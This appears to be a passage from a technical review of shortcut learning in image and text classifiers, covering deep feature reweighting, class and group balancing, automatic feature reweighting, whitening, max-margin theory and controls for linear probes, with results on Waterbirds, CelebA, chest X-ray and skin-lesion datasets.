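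The figures also make it unclear what DFR repaired. If the original network had treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion, pasting one onto a malignant image should have caused more errors, but accuracy was the same with and without it. A simpler explanation for the low scores on malignant lesions is that the training set had more than seven benign images for each malignant one. After retraining, patches made both kinds of lesion easier to classify. The new layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, which would be a new spurious feature.

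Le and colleagues checked whether the retrained network still relied on the patch by using activation maps, which highlight the regions of a picture that contribute most to its score. In some benign images, the network gave more weight to the lesion than before but still responded to the patch. They traced this to entries of the representation that responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. DFR had kept some of these. Other entries responded only to the lesion. Still others responded only to patches or other irrelevant areas, and DFR had set their weights to zero.

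This evidence comes from a few example images, and Le and colleagues warn that activation maps may be inaccurate and that the findings may not hold on other data. A mixed entry also does not prove that the representation is the problem, because a linear classifier can in principle cancel the patch's effect on one entry with its effect on another. DFR's sparsity penalty may have made that harder here, since it set 96% of the weights to zero. Le and colleagues leave open whether the problem is in the logistic regression or in the features.

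### Chest X-rays and medical foundation models

Later studies have focused on pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a drain into the chest. The drain shows up on X-rays, so a network can learn to detect it instead of the collapsed lung. The network then misses untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained networks on X-rays in which the drain and the disease usually went together. They measured AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. When all the sick patients had drains and no healthy ones did, an ERM network scored 0.995. When the pattern was reversed, it scored 0.23, far worse than guessing.

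They then left every layer unchanged and only rescaled the network's final outputs, separately for patients with and without drains, so that a drain no longer counted as evidence of disease. AUROC rose from 0.23 to 0.73. This rescaling can't add information, so the original output must already have contained some evidence of the disease itself, along with a much larger response to the drain. Kina and Petersen conclude that the main bottleneck is the classification head, the small classifier on top of the extractor. That may be slightly overstated, because 0.73 is still mediocre and better features might raise it.

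In the same comparison, DFR did worse than the rescaled network, scoring 0.56 against 0.73 on a measure that combines the two test conditions. ERM scored 0.37. But the comparison favours rescaling, because it requires someone to state whether each new patient has a drain. The test set also had only 100 images. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), training the same classifier on balanced X-rays instead of ones with the drain correlation raised worst-group accuracy from 33.3% to 56.0%, only slightly better than chance.

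A head can learn the shortcut even when the extractor was never trained on the biased data. Kina and Petersen also tested two medical foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on other medical images, and kept both frozen. A head trained on one of them was overconfident about disease in patients with drains and underconfident in those without. The frozen models did better overall than the network trained on the biased X-rays, and rescaling helped them too.

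Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, similarly fitted a logistic regression to frozen features from CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match pictures with captions, and from its medical counterpart, BiomedCLIP. They fitted it first with equal weight on every example, then with more weight on rare groups. They had inferred the groups from a small number of labelled examples.

| Dataset | Equal weights, worst group | Group weights, worst group | DFR on a ResNet-50, worst group |
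|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.1% | 79.4% | 82.2% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 35.6% | 71.0% | 58.6% |
| ISIC 2020 (skin lesions) | 0% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

DFR also had to work with inferred groups, which may partly explain its low scores. Its 82.2% on Waterbirds is more than ten points below what Kirichenko and colleagues got with true group labels. On both medical datasets, the reweighted classifier on BiomedCLIP did much better than DFR on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so the source of the features probably matters too.

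The large rise in worst-group accuracy on the skin lesions comes mostly from changing the class balance. The classifier with equal weights had 98.2% average accuracy and 0% on its worst group, as would be expected if it called nearly every lesion benign. Its AUROC was 0.863, and reweighting lowered this slightly, to 0.835. Reweighting therefore made the classifier more likely to call a lesion malignant, but no better at distinguishing malignant lesions from benign ones.

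For X-rays, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) suggests where in the network the shortcut appears. Probes fitted layer by layer to MedCLIP, another medical vision-language model, showed no difference between patient groups in the first part of the network. From the thirteenth block of layers on, their confidence that a patient had a collapsed lung was higher for healthy patients with drains than for healthy patients without them.

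All these repairs depend on having enough examples that break the correlation, which hospitals often lack. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods on small datasets whose validation sets were as biased as their training sets. Having so few minority examples made the choice of settings unreliable, and methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally did better than DFR and group DRO. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained whole networks and got the best results by both rebalancing the data and training the representation to separate the disease from the spurious feature. This beat rebalancing alone, so the representations could evidently be improved.

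### Why the repair is often partial

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace part of the problem to the averaging step just before the last layer. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 produces a stack of feature maps, each recording how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the picture. The network averages each map over all positions and uses these averages as its representation. If a map responds to the bird at one position and to the forest at another, its average mixes the two.

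Chew and Wang measured the effect on Dominoes images by replacing the core half of one picture with that of another and recording how much the output changed, then doing the same with the spurious half. The core feature's share of the total change was 69.9% for ERM, 81.6% after DFR and 95.6% for a network trained without the correlation, so DFR closed a little under half of the gap. They then replaced the plain average with an attention module, which learns how much weight to give each position in each picture, and trained it together with the last layer on balanced data. The share rose to 95.2%. The frozen feature maps therefore contained nearly everything the task required, and the averaging had discarded much of it.

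The improvement in accuracy was smaller. Across six image datasets, attention beat DFR by one to four points on the minority groups. It did no better than DFR on coloured digits, because the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels and no position contains one without the other.

This may explain some of the differences between kinds of data. Retraining the last layer worked well for backgrounds, which lie beside the object, and poorly for texture, which lies on its surface. Chest drains are more like texture, because they often cross the lung that the network is supposed to examine. The patches in the skin photographs fit this explanation less well, because they lie beside the lesion, yet some entries still responded to both. The change from photographs to sketches doesn't fit it, because a new last layer recovered nearly everything even though the whole picture had changed. But those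 extractors had trained on several domains at once, which may have favoured features that work in more than one style.

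## How much of the gain comes from the balanced data

DFR's held-out data are both balanced and new to the feature extractor. Researchers had to vary one property at a time to find out how much each contributes to the gain.

### Retraining without group labels

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) keeps the held-out data but drops the group labels. Its class-balanced last-layer retraining samples each class equally often, whatever the mix of groups within it, so it needs only class labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks trained by ERM with balanced classes, before and after refitting the last layer on half of the validation set.

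| Last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.6% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| Retrained, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Retrained, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Retrained, groups balanced | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Retraining on fresh data without balancing it helped only on Waterbirds, where each kind of bird already appears equally often on land and on water in the validation set. On CelebA it lowered performance by 24 points, because the original training had balanced the classes and the retraining undid that.

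On Waterbirds and CivilComments, balancing the classes did about as well as balancing the groups. But it also made the groups more balanced, so these results don't show that group balance is unnecessary. On Waterbirds it made all four groups equal in size, and on CivilComments it left each with between 19% and 31% of the data. On CelebA it raised the share of blond men only from 0.9% to 3%, and it did 13 points worse than balancing the groups. MultiNLI's classes are already equal, so balancing them changes nothing.

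Class balance has some effect of its own. LaBonte and colleagues took a CelebA set with 92 images from each group and replaced blond men with blond women, keeping the total constant. Worst-group accuracy was 88.7% with all 92 blond men and 78.2% with 23. With only about two, it was still 61.1%, compared with 44.1% for ERM without class balancing. Two pictures are hardly enough to teach a classifier to ignore gender, so the new layer probably began labeling people blond more often, regardless of gender, because half of its examples were blond.

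The result that seemed to need a different explanation came from an experiment with no validation data. LaBonte and colleagues set aside a random 5% of the training set, trained the network on the rest, and retrained the last layer on the 5%, balancing classes both times. The two parts had the same group imbalance. Yet worst-group accuracy was higher than with class-balanced ERM on the whole training set, rising from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments. It did not change on Waterbirds and fell by three points on MultiNLI. Retraining the layer on data the feature extractor had already seen gave only 66.9% on CelebA and 61.9% on CivilComments. They called the improvement a "free lunch" and did not determine the reason for it.

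### The collapse hypothesis

Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte and Muthukumar, first suspected neural collapse, in which the representations of all the training examples in a class can converge on their average during long training. Most waterbirds in the training set are on water, so that average would mostly reflect waterbirds on water, and the last layer would be biased toward them. Representations of new pictures do not collapse this way, so refitting the layer on new pictures might remove the bias, helped by gradient descent's tendency to favour a wide margin between classes.

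To test this, they tracked the quantity

(1/K) · tr(Σ_A Σ_R⁺)

where K is the number of classes, Σ_A measures how widely representations scatter around their class averages, and Σ_R measures how far apart the averages are. The symbol tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ⁺ for a generalized inverse. If each class shrinks to a point while the classes stay apart, the quantity falls to zero. An exact calculation for ResNet-50 would have taken about 150 gigabytes of memory, so they estimated it with random vectors.

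It dropped during the first few passes through the data and then levelled off. After more than three times the usual amount of training, it was still not approaching zero on any of the four benchmarks, and its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. Hill and colleagues rejected the hypothesis.

However, their measurement may have missed some collapse. They apparently measured ResNet-50's feature maps before the network averages them, since their vectors have 100,352 entries, which is 2,048 maps times 49 positions. The last layer receives only the 2,048 averages, which could have been closer to collapse. The next experiment didn't depend on this.

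### Varying the balance directly

Hill and colleagues next varied the group ratio, the number of minority examples in a class divided by the number of majority examples. They tried five values from 0.05 to 1.0 for the extractor's training set and the same five for the held-out set, keeping the classes balanced and the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they trained the ERM networks on both sets combined.

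Retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the held-out set had a higher ratio than the training set, and it did harm when the ratio was lower. A last layer retrained at a given ratio scored about as well as a whole network trained by ERM at that ratio, especially on CivilComments. The average correlation between the two methods' worst-group accuracies was almost 1 on CivilComments, 0.93 on Waterbirds, about 0.80 on MultiNLI and about 0.75 on CelebA, where one of the five coefficients was only 0.35. Results on the two image datasets were similar when the network was a transformer instead.

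The pattern also held at the benchmarks' natural ratios. For Waterbirds, Hill and colleagues held out a fifth of the training set instead of using the more balanced validation set. On all four datasets, retraining without class balancing then either lowered worst-group accuracy or changed it by no more than the normal variation between runs.

They attribute most of the gain to a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by upsampling, or drawing examples of the rare class more often. When the whole network trains this way, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments deteriorates. Discarding examples of the common class works much better on CelebA. Class-balanced retraining raised a network trained with a poor balancing method to the level of one trained with the best method. Three combinations on CelebA and CivilComments still beat every ERM network by at least one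 standard deviation, so the baseline may not account for all of the gain.

Fresh data probably matter mainly because they allow balancing to work. As with group DRO, giving some training examples more weight changes little once the network fits them all. The network still makes mistakes on new examples, so weighting those does have an effect. On CivilComments, neither balancing nor fresh data did much by itself. Kirichenko and colleagues gained about two points by using balanced groups drawn from the extractor's own training data, while LaBonte and colleagues gained nothing from fresh data that was unbalanced.

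### Why equal weight is not always best

Even if balance is what helps, giving every group equal weight may not be the best choice for last-layer retraining, which often has only a few hundred examples. Equal weight would be right with unlimited data.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out the best weight for a rare class when the aim is to minimize the error on whichever class does worse. Let π be the rare class's share of the data, r = (1 − π)/π the number of common examples per rare one, and δ the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. If each common example has weight 1, each rare one should have weight

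r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ)

The usual weight for rare-class examples is r, which gives both classes the same total weight. Suppose the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per dimension (δ = 0.2). Here r is 4, but the best weight is 7. The extra weight is needed because the classifier fits heavily weighted training examples more closely than new ones from the same class, so they influence it less than their weight suggests. If the rare class has fewer examples than half the number of dimensions, no weight can make the two classes' error rates equal.

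The proof assumes two Gaussian clusters of data and a squared-error loss, and it covers classes, not groups. In a test on CelebA with straight hair as the label, weighting by the formula did much better than weighting by r when only 20 images were available for retraining. To apply the formula, Stromberg and colleagues had to count only the three directions that contained nearly all the variation in the representation.

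Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, reached the opposite recommendation, because they minimized average loss on the test distribution. In their linear regression model, two groups differ by a constant offset. If the minority's share is p_tr in training and p_te in the test data, the best share of the total weight to give it is

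(p_te + η · p_tr) / (1 + η)

where η grows with the noise and the number of features, and shrinks with the number of examples and the difference between the groups. When η is 1, a minority with 10% of the training data and 50% of the test data should get 30% of the weight. More would reduce the bias toward the majority, but it would also make the result depend too much on which few minority examples happened to be in the sample.

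The best balance between groups can be unequal in real data too. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy fall as the groups approached equal size. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best balance there over-represents the majority groups, and Hill and colleagues cite this to explain the fall. Its method uses group-labelled examples to choose weights for other held-out examples. It estimates how slightly increasing each example's weight would change the loss on each labelled group, then adjusts the weights and refits the last layer. This improved on the best earlier method with the same number of group labels by an average of one percentage point, which fits Hill and colleagues' view that equal balance is often close to the best.

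### Finding the minority examples without labels

Some methods raise worst-group accuracy without training on any group labels, which seems to conflict with the importance of group balance. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network by ERM on 80% of the training set and retrain its last layer on the other 20%. Each held-out example i gets a weight proportional to

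β · exp(−γ · pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the original network gave the correct class, and β is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class. The setting γ controls how strongly the method favours badly predicted examples. At γ = 4.4, an example with a probability of 0.05 counts about 50 times as much as one of the same class with a probability of 0.95.

Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) retrains with more weight on examples whose correct class the network gave a low probability. A network that relies on backgrounds does worst on birds with the wrong background, so these weights balance the groups indirectly. The parameter γ sets how strongly the weights depend on the probabilities, and at γ = 0 AFR reduces to class-balanced retraining. On Waterbirds at γ = 4.4, the four groups had 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, although the smallest had about 1% of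 the images. The examples must be new to the network, because it predicts nearly all of its training examples correctly and their probabilities do little to distinguish the groups. AFR raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 90.4% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 82.0% on CelebA.

This approach is limited on CelebA because blond women outnumber blond men by sixteen to one and the network misclassifies many of the women too. A low γ gave blond men too little weight, while a high γ gave blond women so much that accuracy on people with other hair colours fell. Using the true groups to set the weights gave 86%. Qiu and colleagues then trained a small neural network to find any weighting that would balance the four groups, using only the original predictions and the class labels. It failed on CelebA, which suggests that the predictions don't contain enough information to pick out the blond men.

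AFR also uses some group labels indirectly, because Qiu and colleagues choose γ by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. Without tuning, γ = 8 gave 84.1% on Waterbirds but only 61.0% on CelebA, where γ = 2 gave 81.1%. However, five labelled examples were enough to get most of the improvement on Waterbirds.

LaBonte and colleagues tried a related method, adjusting the existing last layer using a small set of selected examples. One version selects those on which the finished network and an earlier snapshot of it disagree most. Their results are the best evidence that group balance doesn't fully explain the gain. On CelebA, four ways of selecting examples produced sets with 2% to 25% blond men, but worst-group accuracy was always between 82% and 85%. On CivilComments, selecting the examples that the network got most wrong gave plenty of minority examples but poor results. The last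 layer could fit fewer than 1% of them, probably because the frozen representation was inadequate for those comments or their labels were wrong.

All of these methods need correct labels from outside the network, even when predictions and disagreements can help find likely minority examples. Which feature is core depends on the task, so only labelled examples in which bird and background conflict can show which one it is. If the held-out set has no such examples, AFR has none to upweight, and LaBonte and colleagues expect their own methods to do poorly too.

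## Why the original last layer gives the spurious feature too much weight

Balanced data give the last layer better weights, but that doesn't explain why training on unbalanced data gives the spurious feature too much weight. In the Waterbirds training set, the bird matches the label in nearly every picture, while the background is misleading in 5% of them. A last layer that used only the bird could therefore fit the training data at least as well as one that used the background. The reason training doesn't produce such a layer is easier to see in logistic regression on a fixed representation, although in a real network the extractor changes at the same time.

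### The max-margin classifier

Write xᵢ for the representation of example i, yᵢ for its label (+1 or −1) and w for the weights. The margin yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is positive when the classifier is right. If one linear classifier gets every training example right, so do infinitely many others, and each of them can bring the logistic loss as close to zero as one likes by scaling up its weights. Gradient descent still heads in one particular direction. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that this is the direction of the max-margin classifier, which solves

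minimize |w|² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i

Logistic regression with a vanishingly small penalty on |w|² produces the same classifier. The result applies to last layers because large networks usually fit their training data almost completely.

Since only the size of the weights counts, features with large values have an advantage. A feature with values ±5 needs a weight of only 0.2 to produce a margin of 1, which adds 0.04 to |w|². A feature with values ±1 needs a weight of 1, which adds 1.

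Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, make this precise by rescaling the representation. Let λₖ be its variance along its k-th principal direction, and divide the coordinate in that direction by √λₖ, so that every direction has variance 1. If vₖ is the weight on the rescaled coordinate, the max-margin classifier minimizes

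Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

under the same constraints. Relying on a high-variance direction therefore costs little. An ordinary penalty on |w|² takes the same form in these coordinates, so the bias also exists when the penalty isn't tiny.

Scale alone doesn't make a classifier rely on the spurious feature. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows this with a dataset of only four distinct points. The core feature is +1 or −1 and always matches the label, while the spurious feature is +B or −B and usually matches it. If the core feature has weight a and the spurious feature has weight s, majority examples require a + Bs ≥ 1 and minority examples require a − Bs ≥ 1. The solution with the smallest weights is a = 1 and s = 0, however large B is and however few minority examples there are. The classifier can only rely on the spurious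 feature if it has another way to get the minority examples right.

### A worked example

The classifier can also use random detail in the representation to memorize training examples. Suppose each example also has a noise vector, a long list of numbers unrelated to its label or background. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights changes that example's score and hardly affects the others. This lets the classifier memorize examples one at a time.

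Suppose the core feature has scale 1, the spurious feature has scale 5, and each noise vector has squared length 400. For simplicity, we assume that the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal and that the classifier memorizes only the n minority examples.

1. Majority examples need a + 5s = 1, so s = (1 − a)/5. This adds 0.04(1 − a)² to |w|².
2. On a minority example the spurious feature counts against the label, so the two features give a margin of a − (1 − a). That falls short of 1 by 2(1 − a).
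3. Adding c times the example's noise vector raises its margin by 400c, so c must be 2(1 − a)/400. This adds 400c² = 0.01(1 − a)² for each minority example.

The total to minimize is

a² + (1 − a)²(0.04 + 0.01n)

and the minimum is at a = (0.04 + 0.01n)/(1.04 + 0.01n). A new minority example has a noise vector that the classifier has never seen, so its average margin comes from the two features alone and equals 2a − 1.

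| Minority examples | Core weight a | Spurious contribution 5s | Average margin, new minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.75 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

With ten minority examples, the classifier fits all of them in training but misclassifies nearly all new ones. The spurious feature contributes more than the core feature until there are 96 minority examples in the training set. Without noise vectors to memorize, the data reduce to the earlier four-point dataset, and the classifier puts all its weight on the core feature.

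The calculation is a simplification, but the result changes little if the classifier can memorize majority examples too. With 1,000 training examples in total, the core weight is then 0.12 for ten minority examples and 0.48 for a hundred.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on similar data, with a spurious feature of scale 5 that matched the label 90% of the time. The classifier always learned the spurious feature first. When there was no noise, it then shifted to the core feature and did well on new minority examples, but with noise it memorized the minority examples and never shifted.

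A linear classifier can give the spurious feature too much weight even when it has fewer weights than training examples. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear model with 300 weights to 1,000 examples that had a core feature that predicted the label perfectly and a spurious feature of scale 10. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model got every training example right but only about 30% of new minority examples. They also proved that the max-margin classifier relies more on the spurious feature than on the core one when the minority is small enough and the spurious scale and the number of dimensions are large enough.

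With real features, the last layer may give the spurious feature too much weight even without separate noise. Nagarajan and colleagues found on handwritten digits that a classifier using only core features needs larger weights the more examples it has to fit. The classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by fitting the majority with the spurious feature and using the core features only for the few remaining examples.

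### Model size and memorization

If memorization makes the spurious feature easier to rely on, models with more room to memorize should do worse on the minority. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, giving every group equal total weight in training. For Waterbirds, they froze a pretrained ResNet-18, expanded its representation into up to 10,000 random features, and fitted a logistic regression to those. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with only 90 random features. Models large enough to fit all the training data had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%. On CelebA, they widened the whole network, and worst-group error rose from 25.6% to more than 60%. Average error improved on both datasets.

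Their explanation depends on how noisy the features are, whereas the worked example depends on their scale. If the core feature is noisy, a classifier that uses it must memorize a constant fraction of all the training examples. A classifier that uses a cleaner spurious feature must memorize only the minority, which takes smaller weights when the minority is small. They proved that the max-margin classifier in their linear model gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong if the majority makes up at least 99.95% of the data, the spurious feature is very clean, and there are enough noise dimensions. With no noise dimensions, weighting the groups equally can keep the worst-group error below one quarter.

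This account also explains why equal group weights stop helping once a model fits every training example. The max-margin problem requires a margin of 1 from every example regardless of its weight in the loss, so reweighting the examples doesn't change the solution. Removing majority examples does change it. In the worked example with 100 minority examples, if the model can memorize every example, cutting the majority from 900 to 100 reduces the spurious weight to zero, because the spurious feature then hurts as many examples as it helps. When Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the CelebA training data, with groups of equal size, the large network's worst-group error was 15.1%.

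Size alone isn't the cause, however. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained networks of many sizes with ordinary ERM and found that the larger ones did no worse on the worst group. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, larger pretrained networks did consistently better. This is compatible with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that ERM did badly at every size. A small model that can't memorize the minority examples under ERM may misclassify them, so its worst-group accuracy has little room to fall as the model grows. Larger pretrained networks may also have better features, which would help however the last layer weights them.

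### Penalties on the weights

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies how a penalty on |w|² affects linear regression with a squared-error loss. In its setup, the label depends only on the core feature and random noise. The paper measures reliance on the spurious feature by replacing the core part of each input with that of an unrelated input, then calculating the covariance between the model's output and the original label. Any positive covariance must come from the spurious part.

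With no penalty and more examples than dimensions, the expected covariance is zero. It rises as the penalty increases, then falls when the penalty is so strong that all outputs shrink towards zero. Given enough data, and core features with equal variance in every direction, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error provably lies in the range where the covariance is still rising. Someone who tunes the penalty on data with the usual correlation will therefore choose a model that uses the background, because the background helps on such data.

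The result without a penalty doesn't apply to logistic regression, because gradient descent on the logistic loss favours small weights anyway. It also doesn't apply to very large models. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a model with many more random features than training examples makes nearly the same predictions as a penalized linear regression, even when the model itself is trained without a penalty.

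In the earlier CelebA experiments, a strong penalty helped group DRO but slightly lowered worst-group accuracy under ERM. The drop under ERM is in the direction that Bombari and Mondelli's theory predicts.

They also found that the model's reliance on the spurious feature depends on how unevenly that feature's variance is spread. Using pictures of boats and trucks, they partly evened out the background's variance before fitting the model. The more they evened it out, the less the model relied on the background.

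### Whitening the representation

Holstege and colleagues apply this idea to the whole representation, without separating core features from spurious ones. They whiten all the training data together, whereas DARE whitens each domain separately. This makes every λₖ equal to 1, so the max-margin objective becomes the unweighted sum of vₖ² and no longer favors high-variance directions.

Standardizing each entry separately doesn't equalize the variance in every direction, because entries can be correlated. If a hundred entries all respond to forest, each has variance 1 after standardizing, but together they still form a direction with very high variance. Whitening can greatly inflate meaningless noise when it divides by a tiny variance, so Holstege and colleagues use a statistical estimate that adjusts the variances first.

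Their theorem covers synthetic data like the worked example, with more noise dimensions than training examples. Let σ² be the variance of the random variation in both features before scaling, and ρ the correlation between the spurious attribute and the label. As the numbers of examples and dimensions grow together, the core weight and the spurious contribution (weight times scale) approach

core: (1 + σ² − ρ²) / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)

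spurious: ρσ² / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)

The values no longer depend on the spurious feature's scale. For σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8 (a 90% match), they are 0.97 and 0.02. Least-squares regression on the two features would give the same coefficients with unlimited data.

The theorem is weaker support for whitening than it appears from these numbers. It assumes that both features are equally noisy. With ρ = 0.8, a spurious feature without noise and a core feature with noise variance 1, least squares would give the spurious feature a weight of 0.59 and the core feature a weight of 0.26. The theorem also assumes that the length of the noise vectors stays fixed as the number of examples grows, and in the worked example the ordinary max-margin classifier also moves to the core feature under those conditions.

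Whitening can leave the classifier unchanged. Holstege and colleagues show that whitening amounts to minimizing the sum of squared margins while keeping each margin at 1 or more, so it changes the classifier only if some training margins are above 1. In the worked example, every training margin equals 1, even when the classifier can memorize majority examples.

The case for whitening is clearer when there are fewer dimensions than examples and the two features have no random variation. In that setting, Holstege and colleagues prove that whitening puts all the weight on the core feature, while Puli and colleagues prove that the ordinary classifier can rely mostly on the spurious one. In simulations with 1,000 examples, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise dimensions than examples, and it was still much more accurate than ordinary logistic regression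 when there were more.

For the benchmarks, Holstege and colleagues trained networks by ERM, froze them and fitted a new last layer to the training representations, balancing only the classes. Whitening the representations raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points over the same procedure without it, while standardizing them lowered it by about ten points. Whitening also significantly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI.

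The last layers in this comparison differed only in how the representation was scaled, so balanced held-out data can't explain the gain. The validation data used for tuning weren't balanced either. In this version of Waterbirds, only 13 of the 1,199 validation images showed waterbirds on land. On the image datasets, the spurious feature therefore gets too much weight partly because of how logistic regression selects among classifiers that fit the same data.

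The explanation does not hold on MultiNLI. Whitening moved the classifier towards lower-variance directions, as it did on the image datasets, but hardly changed worst-group accuracy. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in this sense, and may sometimes be needed to classify the sentences correctly. Whitening also helps less when another method has already reduced the reliance on high-variance directions. It improved DFR and AFR on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets.

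Another cause is the slow convergence of gradient descent. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that the first step moves each weight in proportion to its feature's average agreement with the label. For a core feature of scale 1 and a spurious feature of scale 5 that matches the label 90% of the time, this gives weights in the ratio 1 to 4, so the spurious feature contributes twenty times as much to the score. Later steps correct this very slowly, even when the max-margin classifier would ignore the spurious feature. To isolate the effect, they took a dataset with equal groups and duplicated the majority images until these outnumbered the minority images ten to one. Duplicates don't change the max-margin problem, but the networks still relied more on the spurious feature. Training a new last layer to convergence should remove this cause, but the original layer may have stopped well before converging.

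### What a repair without group labels relies on

Whitening requires no group labels to fit or tune, but like AFR it still requires minority examples with correct class labels. In the theorem's formulas, as ρ approaches 1 and the minority disappears, the core and spurious features each get just under half of the weight, because nothing in the data then distinguishes them. In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land already show that the bird matters and the background doesn't, and group labels only identify which pictures those are.

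Without that help, a method has to assume something about what spurious features are like. Whitening works best if these features lie in high-variance directions. If the task were to name the background instead, whitening would remove an advantage the classifier should keep.

Puli and colleagues assume that a perfect core feature exists and that a good classifier should therefore give every example about the same margin. One of their methods, spectral decoupling, penalizes the square of the network's output. Holstege and colleagues show that for a linear model, this is equivalent to whitening followed by an ordinary weight penalty. Bayat and colleagues assume that a biased network's mistakes on held-out examples reveal the exceptions to a spurious pattern. Their method, memorization-aware training, raises the loss on those examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy for methods trained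 and tuned without true group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, Puli and colleagues | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 78.7% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| ERM, Bayat and colleagues | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.2% |
| Memorization-aware training | 88.1% | 89.9% | 68.1% |

Both methods train the whole network, so their gains may come partly from better features. Group labels are also still useful for tuning. When Puli and colleagues used them to choose settings, plain ERM reached 72.8% on CelebA instead of 57.5%, and spectral decoupling reached 81.4%. Without a test set that has group labels, nobody can tell whether whitening helps on a new dataset, as it does on Waterbirds but not on MultiNLI.

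## What a successful linear probe does and does not show

The new last layer in DFR is a linear probe. If it classifies waterbirds on land correctly, that suggests the network had learned to recognise birds, but there are three weaker explanations. The probe may have assembled the answer from generic activations that almost any network would produce. It may rely on something else that correlates with the label. Or the information may be present in the network without affecting its output. Researchers studying language models ran into these problems before last-layer retraining became popular, and most of the controls come from their work.

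### Generic activations

A probe has adjustable weights of its own, so some of its success may come from its own training. To measure how much, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) paired a real task with a meaningless one. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using representations from the language network ELMo. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags were random, a probe could learn them only by memorizing which word had which tag.

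A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although even the linear one memorized a lot.

The control task is open to criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but the control task gives it only one tag, which makes the task unlike language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the network had random weights, so this accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

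Another control is to probe an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang put a network with random weights on top of ELMo's trained word representations. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's own second layer, so judged by accuracy alone, training that layer made almost no difference. But the gap between accuracy on real tags and on random tags was larger for the trained layer, at 31 points against 21, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

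Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode a property that their task doesn't require. They trained networks on MultiNLI using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A probe on one network's representations still distinguished past from present with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. Most of this information came from pretrained word representations. For a network of the same type trained on all of MultiNLI, starting from random word representations instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%, where chance is 50%.

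The Dominoes networks trained only on digits served the same purpose for images. For Waterbirds, the equivalent baseline is the network pretrained on ImageNet, before it trains on Waterbirds.

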